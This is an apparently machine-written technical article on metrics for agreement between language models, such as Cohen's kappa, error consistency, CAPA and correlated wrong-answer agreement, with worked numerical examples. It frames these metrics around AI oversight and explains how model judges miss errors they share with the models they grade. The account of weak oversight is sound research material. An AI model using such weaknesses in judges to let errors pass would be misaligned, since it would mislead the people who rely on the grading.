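# Measuring agreement between language models from their full output probabilities

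## Answer distributions and agreement beyond chance

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. On a multiple-choice test, those probabilities become a distribution over the options. Researchers can compare two models on the same test by the option to which each gives the highest probability, or by all the probabilities. Measures of agreement reduce that comparison to one number. The older measures come from the social sciences and medicine, where researchers used them to assess how far two human raters agreed. They use single answers, while newer measures use the probabilities. The difficulty with both kinds is that two good test-takers will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right.

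### From a question to an answer distribution

Language models process text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

For a multiple-choice question, only a few tokens matter. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, prompted their models to reply with only a letter, read the logits for A, B, C and D at the end of the prompt, and applied softmax to those four. If the logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 31.2. Dividing each by this sum gives the model's answer distribution for the question, 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The option with the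 highest probability, here A, is the model's top-1 answer. An evaluator can also score the full text of each option instead of its letter, as Qian, Samuel and colleagues did in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), but this can give a different distribution.

Most test results keep only the top-1 answer. On a two-option question, the distributions (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) are almost identical, but their top-1 answers differ, so a count of matching answers records a disagreement. The same count records an agreement between (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49), although the first puts nearly all the probability on one option and the second splits it almost evenly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses both examples to argue that similarity measures should include the probabilities.

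With more than two options, the discarded probabilities also show which wrong answers are the main alternatives to the top-1 answer. A model at (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01) gives nearly all the remaining probability to one alternative, while a model at (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) divides it equally among three. Discarding these probabilities can also hide changes within a single model. Qian and colleagues note that the probability of the correct answer can rise steadily during training while accuracy stays the same until that answer becomes the most likely.

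### Why anyone measures similarity

Much of the interest in measuring agreement between models comes from what Goel and colleagues call AI oversight. A developer may have one model mark another's answers, or may train one model on labels that another has produced. If the judge or supervisor makes the same mistakes as the model it oversees, it will miss them.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model, the judge, as the answer key for marking other models. A wrong answer passed as correct whenever the judge had made the same error, and judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random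 choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, k judges with average error correlation r are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. For this panel that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have been right in 99.99% of such cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a weaker correlation, 0.21,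 in a bank of ten judges, for which the same formula gives about 3.5 votes. Judges from different providers in that bank were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, so using several providers does not remove the need to measure the correlation.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, but this share rises with accuracy even when the models are right or wrong independently of each other. If two such models are each right on 90% of questions, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they agree on at least 81%. If each is right on 50%, both are right on only 25%.

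The same thing happens with a cruder measure of overlap, which counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, puts this overlap at 90.5% for two independent observers who are each 95% accurate, and at 60% for two who are each about 72% accurate. Ranking model pairs by raw overlap would therefore mostly rank them by accuracy.

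The usual remedy subtracts the agreement expected of unrelated models and rescales what is left:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The result is 1 for complete agreement, 0 when the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and negative when they agree less often. Many measures share this form but differ in how they define observed agreement and how they calculate the agreement expected from unrelated models. The second choice determines what a value of zero means.

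Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the best-known measure of agreement beyond chance. It applies to two raters who sort the same items into categories. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater used every category equally often as before but without regard to the item. Suppose two models label 100 messages as "allow" or "block". Both allow 60, both block 20, and each allows ten that the other blocks. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each model allows 70% of messages and blocks 30%, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

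This calculation does not require a correct answer. That suits raters who code survey replies, where there may not be one, but it suits multiple-choice tests poorly. The letter A stands for something different in every question, so how often a model answers A reveals little, and kappa computed over letters does not adjust for accuracy.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, solved the problem by changing the categories. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures as people do, which accuracy alone cannot show. Their measure, error consistency, is Cohen's kappa with "right" and "wrong" as the two categories. Observed agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Chance agreement depends only on the two accuracies:

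acc1·acc2 + (1 − acc1)(1 − acc2)

Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and another gets 80. Both are right on 76 and both are wrong on 6, so observed agreement is 0.82. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so error consistency is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.31. The two unrelated models from earlier, each 90% accurate, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. Their observed agreement is also 0.82, but this equals their chance agreement, so their error consistency is zero. Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure and found that the networks were highly consistent with one another but barely more consistent with people than chance would predict.

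*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets error consistency in terms of copying. If two models are equally accurate, a value of 0.3 is what would result if one copied 30% of the other's rights and wrongs and was otherwise independent. The value is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high it can go. In the example with 90 and 80 right answers, the models can agree on at most 90 questions, 80 that both get right and 10 that both get wrong, so error consistency cannot exceed (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26, or 0.62. It is always zero if exactly one model is perfect, and undefined if both are, because the formula then divides zero by zero. A low value may therefore reflect a difference in ability more than a difference in which questions are hard for the models.

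For questions with several wrong options, a more serious flaw is that error consistency treats all wrong answers as the same. Imagine ten four-option questions. Two models get the same five right, and on the other five both are wrong but never choose the same option. Observed agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.5, and error consistency is 1, the maximum. A pair that chose the same wrong option all five times would also score 1. The difference matters for oversight, because a model that grades its partner against its own answers would reject all five errors in the first pair and accept all five in the second. Such cases are not rare. On the first leaderboard of Kim and colleagues, models that are both wrong choose the same answer 60% of the time, so in the other 40% of joint errors, error consistency counts different answers as agreement. The flaw disappears when there are only two options,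 because there is only one wrong answer to choose.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, count only identical wrong answers and leave out cases where both models are right. They reason that people add a second model to guard against failure, and agreement on correct answers has no bearing on that. Goel and colleagues keep agreement on correct answers, distinguish between different wrong answers, and use answer distributions instead of top-1 answers. The next section works through their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

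### Accuracy, sharpness and calibration

Two models can give the same answers with very different degrees of confidence, so several quantities are needed to compare them. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the top-1 answer is correct. Mean correct probability is the probability a model gives to the correct answer, averaged over all questions, whether or not that answer came top.

Sharpness is how concentrated an answer distribution is on a few answers. As Syrjänen stresses in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025), it depends only on the distribution, not on which answer is correct. Syrjänen's measure runs from 0, when every option has equal probability, to 1, when one option has all of it. With two options, it is the larger probability minus the smaller.

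A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often its answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives probability 0.8 should be correct. Calibration therefore depends on both the model's distributions and the correct answers. A model is overconfident when its probabilities are too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compute overconfidence as the average probability on the chosen answer minus accuracy.

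Suppose two models answer 100 two-option questions, choose the same answer every time, and get 60 right. Model P always puts 0.9 on its choice, and model Q always puts 0.6. P is sharper, but Q is better calibrated because its probability matches their 60% accuracy.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability on the top-1 answer | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Sharpness | 0.80 | 0.20 |
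| Overconfidence | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Mean correct probability | 0.58 | 0.52 |

P is sharp but badly calibrated, while Q is perfectly calibrated but not sharp at all. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a calibrated forecast without sharpness as potentially uninformative, and a sharp one without calibration as untrustworthy. Any measure that uses only top-1 answers would not distinguish P from Q.

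The last row of the table gives the mean correct probability, which is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 for P and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 for Q. Goel and colleagues describe this quantity as approaching accuracy when a model is perfectly calibrated. Q is perfectly calibrated, but its mean correct probability is 0.08 below its accuracy, because the first approaches the second only if the model is also sharp.

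The usual way to change sharpness is temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. With the logits 3, 2, 1 and 0 from earlier, a temperature of 2 lowers the probability of the top-1 answer from 0.64 to 0.46, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.86. The order of the options never changes, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has exactly the same effect, so the logits aren't needed. A temperature of about 5.4 turns every distribution of model P into the matching distribution of model Q.

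Fitting the temperature on questions with known answers is a common way to correct calibration, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest of the methods it compared and often the most effective. But a single temperature either flattens all of a model's distributions or sharpens them all, so it can't correct both overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and on average the models gave 88% to answers that were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on difficult logic questions from a law-school entrance test but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

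According to Mattei and Loureiro, language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which they learn to predict text, but later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning tends to damage that calibration. The versions of a model before and after this fine-tuning may therefore agree on most top-1 answers but have very different answer distributions.

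## How CAPA is computed

Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) has the same form as error consistency, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), but Goel and colleagues changed the calculation of both terms. They wanted a measure that meets three requirements:

- It adjusts for the models' accuracy.
- It distinguishes between different mistakes, so two models that choose different wrong options count as disagreeing.
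- It uses the probabilities that the models give to the options, not only their top-1 answers.

Error consistency adjusts for accuracy, but it treats all wrong answers as the same and ignores probabilities. A count of matching top-1 answers distinguishes between mistakes but doesn't adjust for accuracy or use probabilities. Divergences such as Jensen-Shannon compare whole answer distributions, but two accurate models will usually have a low divergence because both put most of their probability on the correct options.

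### Observed agreement

For one question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. Observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions:

observed agreement = mean over questions of Σ p1(o)·p2(o)

Here p1(o) and p2(o) are the probabilities that model 1 and model 2 give to option o, and Σ means a sum over the options.

The sum is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each independently drew its answer at random from its own answer distribution. Both would draw A with probability p1(A)·p2(A), both would draw B with probability p1(B)·p2(B), and so on for the remaining options.

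For the two pairs in the previous section, the sum of products is 0.50 for (0.49, 0.51) with (0.51, 0.49) and 0.51 for (0.99, 0.01) with (0.51, 0.49). In both pairs, at least one model splits its probability almost evenly between the two answers, so the models' draws would match about half the time. The nearly identical pair therefore scores no higher than the pair whose distributions are far apart, because the sum measures how often draws would match, not how close the distributions are.

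### Chance agreement

Chance agreement is the rate at which two unrelated models would match if they had the same mean probabilities of being correct, p̄1 and p̄2, as the real models. Two such models would both draw the correct option with probability p̄1·p̄2 and both draw wrong options with probability (1 − p̄1)(1 − p̄2).

Two wrong draws match only if they land on the same wrong option. A question with n options has n − 1 wrong ones, and CAPA's baseline treats them as equally likely. Whichever wrong option one model draws, the other then has a 1/(n − 1) chance of drawing it too. This gives the full formula:

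chance agreement = p̄1·p̄2 + (1 − p̄1)(1 − p̄2) · mean[1/(options − 1)]

The mean in the last factor matters only when questions have different numbers of options. If half the questions on a test have two options and half have five, the factor is the average of 1 and 1/4, or 0.625. Using the average number of options, 3.5, would incorrectly give 1/(3.5 − 1) = 0.4.

CAPA treats wrong options as equally likely because a test-writer can put the options in any order, so a model's average probability for option D doesn't show which kinds of wrong answer it prefers. Leaving out the last factor would require the much stronger assumption that two unrelated models choose the same wrong option whenever both are wrong. With four options, if both models give the correct option a mean probability of 0.6, chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3 = 0.41 with the factor and 0.52 without it. Real wrong options are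 rarely equally tempting, and the next section covers how much this matters.

The formula also keeps the two models' means separate. On two-option questions, models with means of 0.8 and 0.2 have a chance agreement of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while two models with means of 0.5 have a chance agreement of 0.5. If both pairs have an observed agreement of 0.5, the first pair scores 0.26 and the second scores 0. Replacing each model's mean with the pair's average would give both pairs a score of 0, even though models with different abilities should match less often by chance.

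### A two-question example

Goel and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two models and two questions that each have two options. The correct answer is the first option on question 1 and the second option on question 2.

| | Question 1 (first option correct) | Question 2 (second option correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.4 |

The sum of products is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 on question 1 and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on question 2. Observed agreement is the average, 0.61.

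Model 1 gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.2 on the second, for a mean of 0.55. Model 2 gives it 0.7 and 0.4, which also average 0.55. With two options per question, the last factor in the formula is 1, so chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505.

CAPA is therefore (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.105 / 0.495, or 0.21.

Using only the top-1 answers gives a very different result. Both models choose the first option on each question, so both get question 1 right and question 2 wrong. Discrete CAPA, which assigns probability 1 to each top-1 answer and 0 to the other options, gives the maximum score, as does error consistency.

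| | CAPA | Discrete CAPA | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mean correct probability or accuracy, each model | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance agreement | 0.505 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Result | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Chance agreement hardly changes, so nearly all of the gap comes from observed agreement. Goel and colleagues regard 1.00 as an overestimate because it doesn't reflect the difference between the models' probabilities. Both models' uncertainty about their answers also lowers CAPA. Even a model compared with itself scores below 1 unless it puts all its probability on one option every time.

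CAPA is above zero in this example because both models give the correct option more probability on question 1 than on question 2. If model 2 instead gave it 0.4 on question 1 and 0.7 on question 2, its mean probability for the correct option would still be 0.55, but observed agreement would fall to 0.40 and CAPA to −0.21. When every question has two options, the numerator of CAPA is twice the covariance between the models' probabilities for the correct option. This covariance is positive when the two models' probabilities tend to be high on the same questions and low on the same questions. *More Accurate, Less Human* similarly shows that error consistency between a vision model and a group of people is a rescaled covariance between the model's right and wrong answers and the share of people who get each picture right.

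### Different mistakes

Two-option questions can't show how CAPA distinguishes between mistakes. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) uses CAPA to compare a model's answers to the same questions in different languages, and gives an example with three options.

In the example, both models assign probability 0.50 to the same option on each of three questions, but they differ in which option they rank second. On the first question their distributions are (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.05, 0.45), and the other two questions follow the same pattern. Observed agreement is 0.25 + 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.295. If the shared top option is correct on every question, each model's mean probability for the correct answer is 0.5, and chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/2 = 0.375. CAPA is then (0.295 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) ≈ −0.13.

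The models have the same top-1 answer on every question, but CAPA is negative because they put most of their remaining probability on different wrong options. If both put the 0.45 on the same wrong option, observed agreement would rise to 0.455 and CAPA to 0.13, with no change in their accuracies or mean correct probabilities.

### Where the correct answers come in

Observed agreement doesn't depend on which option is correct, so researchers can calculate it even for questions with no marked answer or no correct answer. Chance agreement does need the correct answers, because its calculation starts from the probability each model gives them. Users of *lm-sim*, a Python package on PyPI that computes CAPA, therefore have to supply the correct option for every question along with the two models' distributions.

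The answer key can change CAPA considerably. Suppose the first option were correct on both questions in the two-question example. The distributions and the observed agreement of 0.61 would stay the same, but the mean correct probabilities would become 0.85 and 0.65. Chance agreement would rise to 0.85 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.605, and CAPA would fall from 0.21 to 0.01. The two models would agree about as often as unrelated models with the same mean correct probabilities. Discrete CAPA would be undefined because both models would answer every question correctly, and error consistency is undefined in that case too.

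Mistakes in an answer key affect CAPA even though they don't change observed agreement. Opinion questions have no answer key, so researchers need a different baseline for them.

### Reduction to error consistency

CAPA is the same as error consistency when every question has two options and each model puts probability 1 on its top-1 answer. The sum of products for a question is then 1 when the answers match and 0 when they differ. With only one wrong option, matching answers are either both right or both wrong, so observed agreement is the same as in error consistency. Each model's mean correct probability equals its accuracy, because it gives the correct option probability 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. The last factor in chance agreement is 1, which leaves acc1·acc2 + (1 − acc1)(1 − acc2), the formula Geirhos and colleagues used.

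With more than two options, discrete CAPA and error consistency differ. In the previous section's example, both pairs of models share five right answers on ten four-option questions, but one pair makes different mistakes on the rest and the other makes identical mistakes. Error consistency is 1 for both pairs. For discrete CAPA, chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 0.33 for both, but observed agreement is 0.5 for the pair with different mistakes and 1 for the pair with identical mistakes, so the first pair scores 0.25 and the second scores 1.

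This example also shows why Goel and colleagues had to change both terms. If they had counted only matching answers as observed agreement but kept the old formula for chance agreement, chance agreement would be 0.5 for both pairs, and the pair with different mistakes would score 0. That score would be too low, because the two models get the same five questions right, while unrelated models with the same accuracy would both be right on only a quarter of the questions.

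### More than two models

For a group of models, Goel and colleagues average observed agreement and chance agreement separately over all pairs, then apply the formula once to the two averages. Suppose we add a third model to the two-question example. It gives the two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on question 1, and 0.3 and 0.7 on question 2. The mean probability it gives the correct option is 0.65.

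| Pair | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | 0.61 | 0.505 | 0.212 |
| Models 1 and 3 | 0.48 | 0.515 | −0.072 |
| Models 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.515 | −0.031 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.512 | 0.036 |

Applying the formula to the averages gives (0.53 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), which is 0.038 with unrounded inputs. The average of the three CAPA values is slightly lower, at 0.036, because each pair's value has its own denominator. The difference is usually small when the models have similar accuracies. *More Accurate, Less Human* compared the two methods for error consistency between 45 vision models and a panel of ten people whose accuracies ranged from 0.59 to 0.84, and the results never differed by more than 0.013.

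A single value for a group can hide differences between pairs of models, so it makes sense to report the value for each pair as well. In this example, the group's value is close to zero, but one pair agrees more than expected by chance and two agree less.

A similar choice arises when a test covers several subjects, and here it can matter much more. Mishra and colleagues pool all the questions in a group and calculate CAPA once, instead of calculating it for each subject and averaging. For example, a test might have an easy subject and a hard one, with the same number of two-option questions in each. Both models have a mean correct probability of 0.9 on the easy subject and 0.5 on the hard one, and their probabilities are unrelated within each subject, so CAPA is 0 for each. Over the whole test, observed agreement is the average of 0.82 and 0.50, or 0.66. Both means are 0.7, so chance agreement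 is 0.58. The combined CAPA is 0.08 / 0.42 = 0.19, all of which comes from both models doing better on the same subject.

### Classification

In a classification task, the possible answers mean the same thing on every item. For example, a model that labels reviews always chooses from the classes positive, negative and neutral. Goel and colleagues calculate CAPA for these tasks in the same way, but use the number of classes instead of the number of options.

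Fixed classes also remove the need to assume that wrong answers are equally likely. Goel and colleagues suggest averaging the probability that each model wrongly gives to each class, multiplying the two models' averages for each class, and summing the products to get the chance agreement on wrong answers. Suppose every review is really positive or negative, and two models each give 0.6 to the correct class and 0.4 to "neutral". Under the standard formula, their chance agreement on wrong answers is 0.4 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.08. With the class averages, it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, because both models put all their wrong probability on "neutral".

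A shared preference for one class can raise CAPA even when two models decide independently. Suppose half of all cases are good, and two models each approve 90% of cases at random, whether the cases are good or bad. Each model is right on 90% of the good cases and 10% of the bad ones, or 50% overall. Their decisions match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and discrete CAPA is 0.64. When discrete CAPA is calculated separately for good and bad cases, it is 0 for each group. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, likewise separated good cases from bad when they estimated how often each of 28 language models approves and how strongly each pair's approve-or-reject votes are correlated.

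### Free-form answers

When a model writes its own answer, there is no list of options to sum over, and the probability of a whole answer depends on a long sequence of tokens. Goel and colleagues recommend discrete CAPA for this case. Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer. Goel and colleagues assume that two unrelated models will almost never write the same wrong answer, so chance agreement is acc1·acc2. The multiple-choice formula approaches this value as the number of options grows and 1/(options − 1) shrinks to zero.

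Mishra and colleagues give an example in which two models answer six questions, getting the same five right and giving different wrong answers to the sixth. Observed agreement is 5/6, chance agreement is 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36, and the result is 5/11, or 0.45. Cohen's kappa, which does not adjust for accuracy, is 0.71 for the same answers. The answers are labels from a set of three, so the classification formula would also apply. That formula also allows for the small chance that wrong answers match, which raises chance agreement from 0.69 to 0.71 and lowers the result to 0.43.

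Not all researchers use the free-form version. Tieman and Markou excluded tests with numeric answers from their comparison with CAPA, saying that CAPA is undefined for them. The multiple-choice formula is undefined for these tests because it needs the number of answer options, but the free-form version can be computed without it.

### Negative values

A CAPA of 1 means complete agreement, but complete disagreement doesn't generally give −1. Suppose two models answer two-option questions, and one always puts all its probability on the first option while the other puts all of its on the second. If the first option is correct 90% of the time, the models' accuracies are 0.9 and 0.1. Observed agreement is 0 and chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so CAPA is −0.18 / 0.82 = −0.22. Complete disagreement gives −1 only when chance agreement is 0.5. Error consistency has the same limitation.

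Goel and colleagues consider this unimportant for ordinary tests, because developers train models to be accurate and accurate models always agree to some extent. For other uses, such as comparing preferences, they suggest a different denominator when observed agreement is below chance. This denominator is chance agreement minus the lowest possible observed agreement, which they take to be p̄1 + p̄2 − 1, or zero if that is negative. For the two opposed models, the lowest possible agreement is 0, so the adjusted result is −0.18 / 0.18 = −1.

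## What a CAPA value counts as similarity

The two models in the two-question example have a CAPA of 0.21, so they agree more than unrelated models with the same mean correct probabilities would. The extra agreement may come from both models giving the correct option a lower probability on the same questions, or from both favoring the same wrong options. CAPA combines these two sources, so the value alone does not show how much each contributes.

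### Two options: a covariance

Take a test on which every question has two options, and let a and b be the probabilities that the two models give to the correct one. They give 1 − a and 1 − b to the wrong one, so the sum of products for a question is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + 2ab

Observed agreement is the average of this over all questions, or 1 − ā − b̄ + 2·mean(ab), where ā and b̄ are the mean correct probabilities. Chance agreement is āb̄ + (1 − ā)(1 − b̄), which expands to 1 − ā − b̄ + 2āb̄. When one is subtracted from the other, only 2·(mean(ab) − āb̄) remains. The part in brackets is the covariance of a and b, so

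CAPA = 2·Cov(a, b) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, a is 0.9 and then 0.2, and b is 0.7 and then 0.4. The products are 0.63 and 0.08, which average 0.355, and āb̄ is 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. The covariance is the difference, 0.0525. Twice that is 0.105, and dividing by 0.495 gives 0.21 again.

With two options, then, CAPA depends only on whether the models tend to be right on the same questions and how much their probabilities vary. Model 2's probability for the correct option falls from 0.7 on the first question to 0.4 on the second. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.2, as model 1's does, the covariance would be 0.1225 and CAPA would be 0.49. If two equally accurate models always put probability 1 on a single option, CAPA equals the ordinary correlation between their right-or-wrong results.

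### More options: difficulty and wrong answers

With more than two options, two models can both be wrong without matching. Let M be the probability that their draws match on a question, given that both draws are wrong. The sum of products for that question is then ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)·M, while the baseline assumes that M is 1/(n − 1) for a question with n options. If all questions have the same number of options, the excess over chance splits into two terms:

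observed − chance = n/(n − 1) · Cov(a, b) + mean[(1 − a)(1 − b)(M − 1/(n − 1))]

The term with the covariance measures shared difficulty. It is slightly larger than the covariance because models that are wrong on the same questions also have more opportunities to choose the same wrong option by chance. The other term measures agreement on particular wrong options beyond what chance would produce. It is zero when there are two options, because M and 1/(n − 1) are then both 1.

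The split explains the values of four pairs from the previous section. Two pairs answer ten four-option questions and get the same five right. The other two answer three-option questions, always give 0.50 to the correct option, and differ only in how they divide the remaining 0.50.

| Pair | Shared difficulty | Wrong options | Excess | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same five right, different mistakes | 0.333 | −0.167 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
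| Same five right, identical mistakes | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| Always 0.50 on the correct option, different second choices | 0 | −0.080 | −0.080 | −0.13 |
| Always 0.50 on the correct option, same second choice | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.13 |

Two models can therefore have a CAPA of 0.25 despite a strong tendency to fail on the same questions, because their tendency to fail in different ways partly cancels it. Anyone with the answer distributions can compute the two terms separately.

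The split is not exact when questions have different numbers of options, as in MMLU-Pro, one of the tests that Goel and colleagues used. Suppose that half the questions have two options and half have five, and that two models guess uniformly on all of them. Observed agreement is the average of 1/2 and 1/5, or 0.35. The formula puts chance agreement higher, at 0.39, because it averages the models' error rates and the factor 1/(n − 1) separately. This ignores the fact that guessers are wrong less often on two-option questions, where wrong answers always match. CAPA is therefore −0.06 instead of 0. Grouping questions by number of options avoids this error.

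### Shared difficulty

Two models built by separate teams from separate data can have a CAPA of 0.33 if, on a four-option test, both know the answers to the same easy half of the questions and guess uniformly on the hard half. Their sampled answers always match on the easy half and match a quarter of the time on the hard half, so observed agreement is 0.625. Each model gives the correct answer a mean probability of 0.625, which makes chance agreement 0.4375. CAPA is then (0.625 − 0.4375) / (1 − 0.4375) = 0.33.

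All of that comes from the covariance. On the hard half alone, CAPA would be 0. Adding easy questions raises it to 0.33 without any change in either model, which suggests that the value depends on the test as much as on the models. This happens because the baseline used by Goel and colleagues assumes that unrelated models are right on a random subset of the questions. Hardly any real model fits that assumption, since some questions are harder for almost every model. Two capable models will therefore usually score above zero even if they share nothing but competence.

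But difficulty also depends on who is answering. *More Accurate, Less Human* sets out to measure shared difficulty. It calls error consistency a "difficulty-alignment" measure and uses it to compare vision models with ten people who identified objects from 80 silhouettes. The correlation between a model's right answers and the share of people who got each picture right was 0.53 for SigLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models were more accurate than the people and both saw the same pictures, so the gap can't be a property of the test.

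It also matters for oversight. If a supervising model is unreliable on the same questions as the model it supervises, its labels are worst where they are needed most, whatever the reason for the overlap. The reason matters when inferring that two models share training data or inherited a flaw from a common ancestor. A positive CAPA is weak evidence of either unless other pairs of models with similar accuracy score lower on the same test.

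Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty could explain one of their main results, that more capable models have higher CAPA with one another. They grouped questions by the share of models that answered correctly and computed average CAPA for each group. The average was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise for the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. The check gives some reassurance that difficulty does not explain the overall level of CAPA, because questions within a group differ less in difficulty, which limits the covariance. It tests the trend less directly, since the averages combine models of all capabilities. A direct test would measure whether CAPA still rises with capability among questions of equal difficulty.

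### Tempting wrong options

CAPA's baseline has a second problem besides shared difficulty. It gives every wrong option the same probability, but many multiple-choice questions include one that a careless reader would pick, such as the result of forgetting a minus sign.

Suppose two unrelated models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly and make their errors independently. When either is wrong, it picks one tempting wrong option 75% of the time and each of the other two 12.5% of the time. Two wrong answers then match with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 0.59, while CAPA's chance baseline assumes 0.33. Observed agreement is 0.455, chance agreement is 0.413, and CAPA is 0.07. The effect grows as accuracy falls, because both models are wrong on more questions. With the same options, CAPA is 0.01 at 90% accuracy and 0.17 at 30%. Comparing an easy test with a hard one could therefore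 show a difference in similarity that comes entirely from the wrong options.

The match rate of 0.59 is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found among real models. Neither their figure nor CAPA shows how much of the matching came from tempting options and how much from similarities between the models.

### Correlated wrong-answer agreement

Tieman and Markou estimate how tempting each wrong answer is from the answers of other models. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times per question, and compared all 703 pairs. Five answers from each model give 25 pairings per question. Their measure, correlated wrong-answer agreement, starts from a raw rate:

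raw rate = pairings with the same wrong answer / pairings with at least one wrong answer

Suppose the correct answer to a question is A. One model answers A twice and B three times, and the other answers A once, B twice and C twice. Of the 25 possible pairings of their answers, both models give B in 3 × 2 = 6 and both give A in 2 × 1 = 2. The raw rate leaves out the pairings where both are correct, so for this question it is 6 / (25 − 2) = 0.26. For a whole benchmark, Tieman and Markou add up the numerators and denominators separately over all questions before dividing.

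The rate expected by chance is

e1·e2 / (e1 + e2 − e1·e2) × h

Here e1 and e2 are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the probability that both are wrong, given that at least one is. The factor h replaces CAPA's 1/(n − 1). It is the probability that two wrong answers from the other 36 models to the same question match, averaged over the questions that both models in the pair got wrong at least once. If those 36 models gave 100 wrong answers to a question, 70 of them B, 20 C and 10 D, the probability for that question would be 0.54. The last step is the usual (raw − expected) / (1 − expected).

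The method uses repeated sampling instead of the probabilities in an answer distribution, so it works for models whose probabilities are not public. It also works for numeric answers, because it never uses the number of options. Its largest difference from CAPA is that it doesn't count agreement on correct answers.

The examples above show what the new baseline corrects. In each row, the two models are unrelated, and the other models in the population behave like those two.

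| Two unrelated models, four options | CAPA | Corrected wrong-answer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate, wrong options equally likely | 0 | 0 |
| 60% accurate, one tempting wrong option | 0.07 | 0 |
| Know the same half, guess on the rest | 0.33 | 0.13 |

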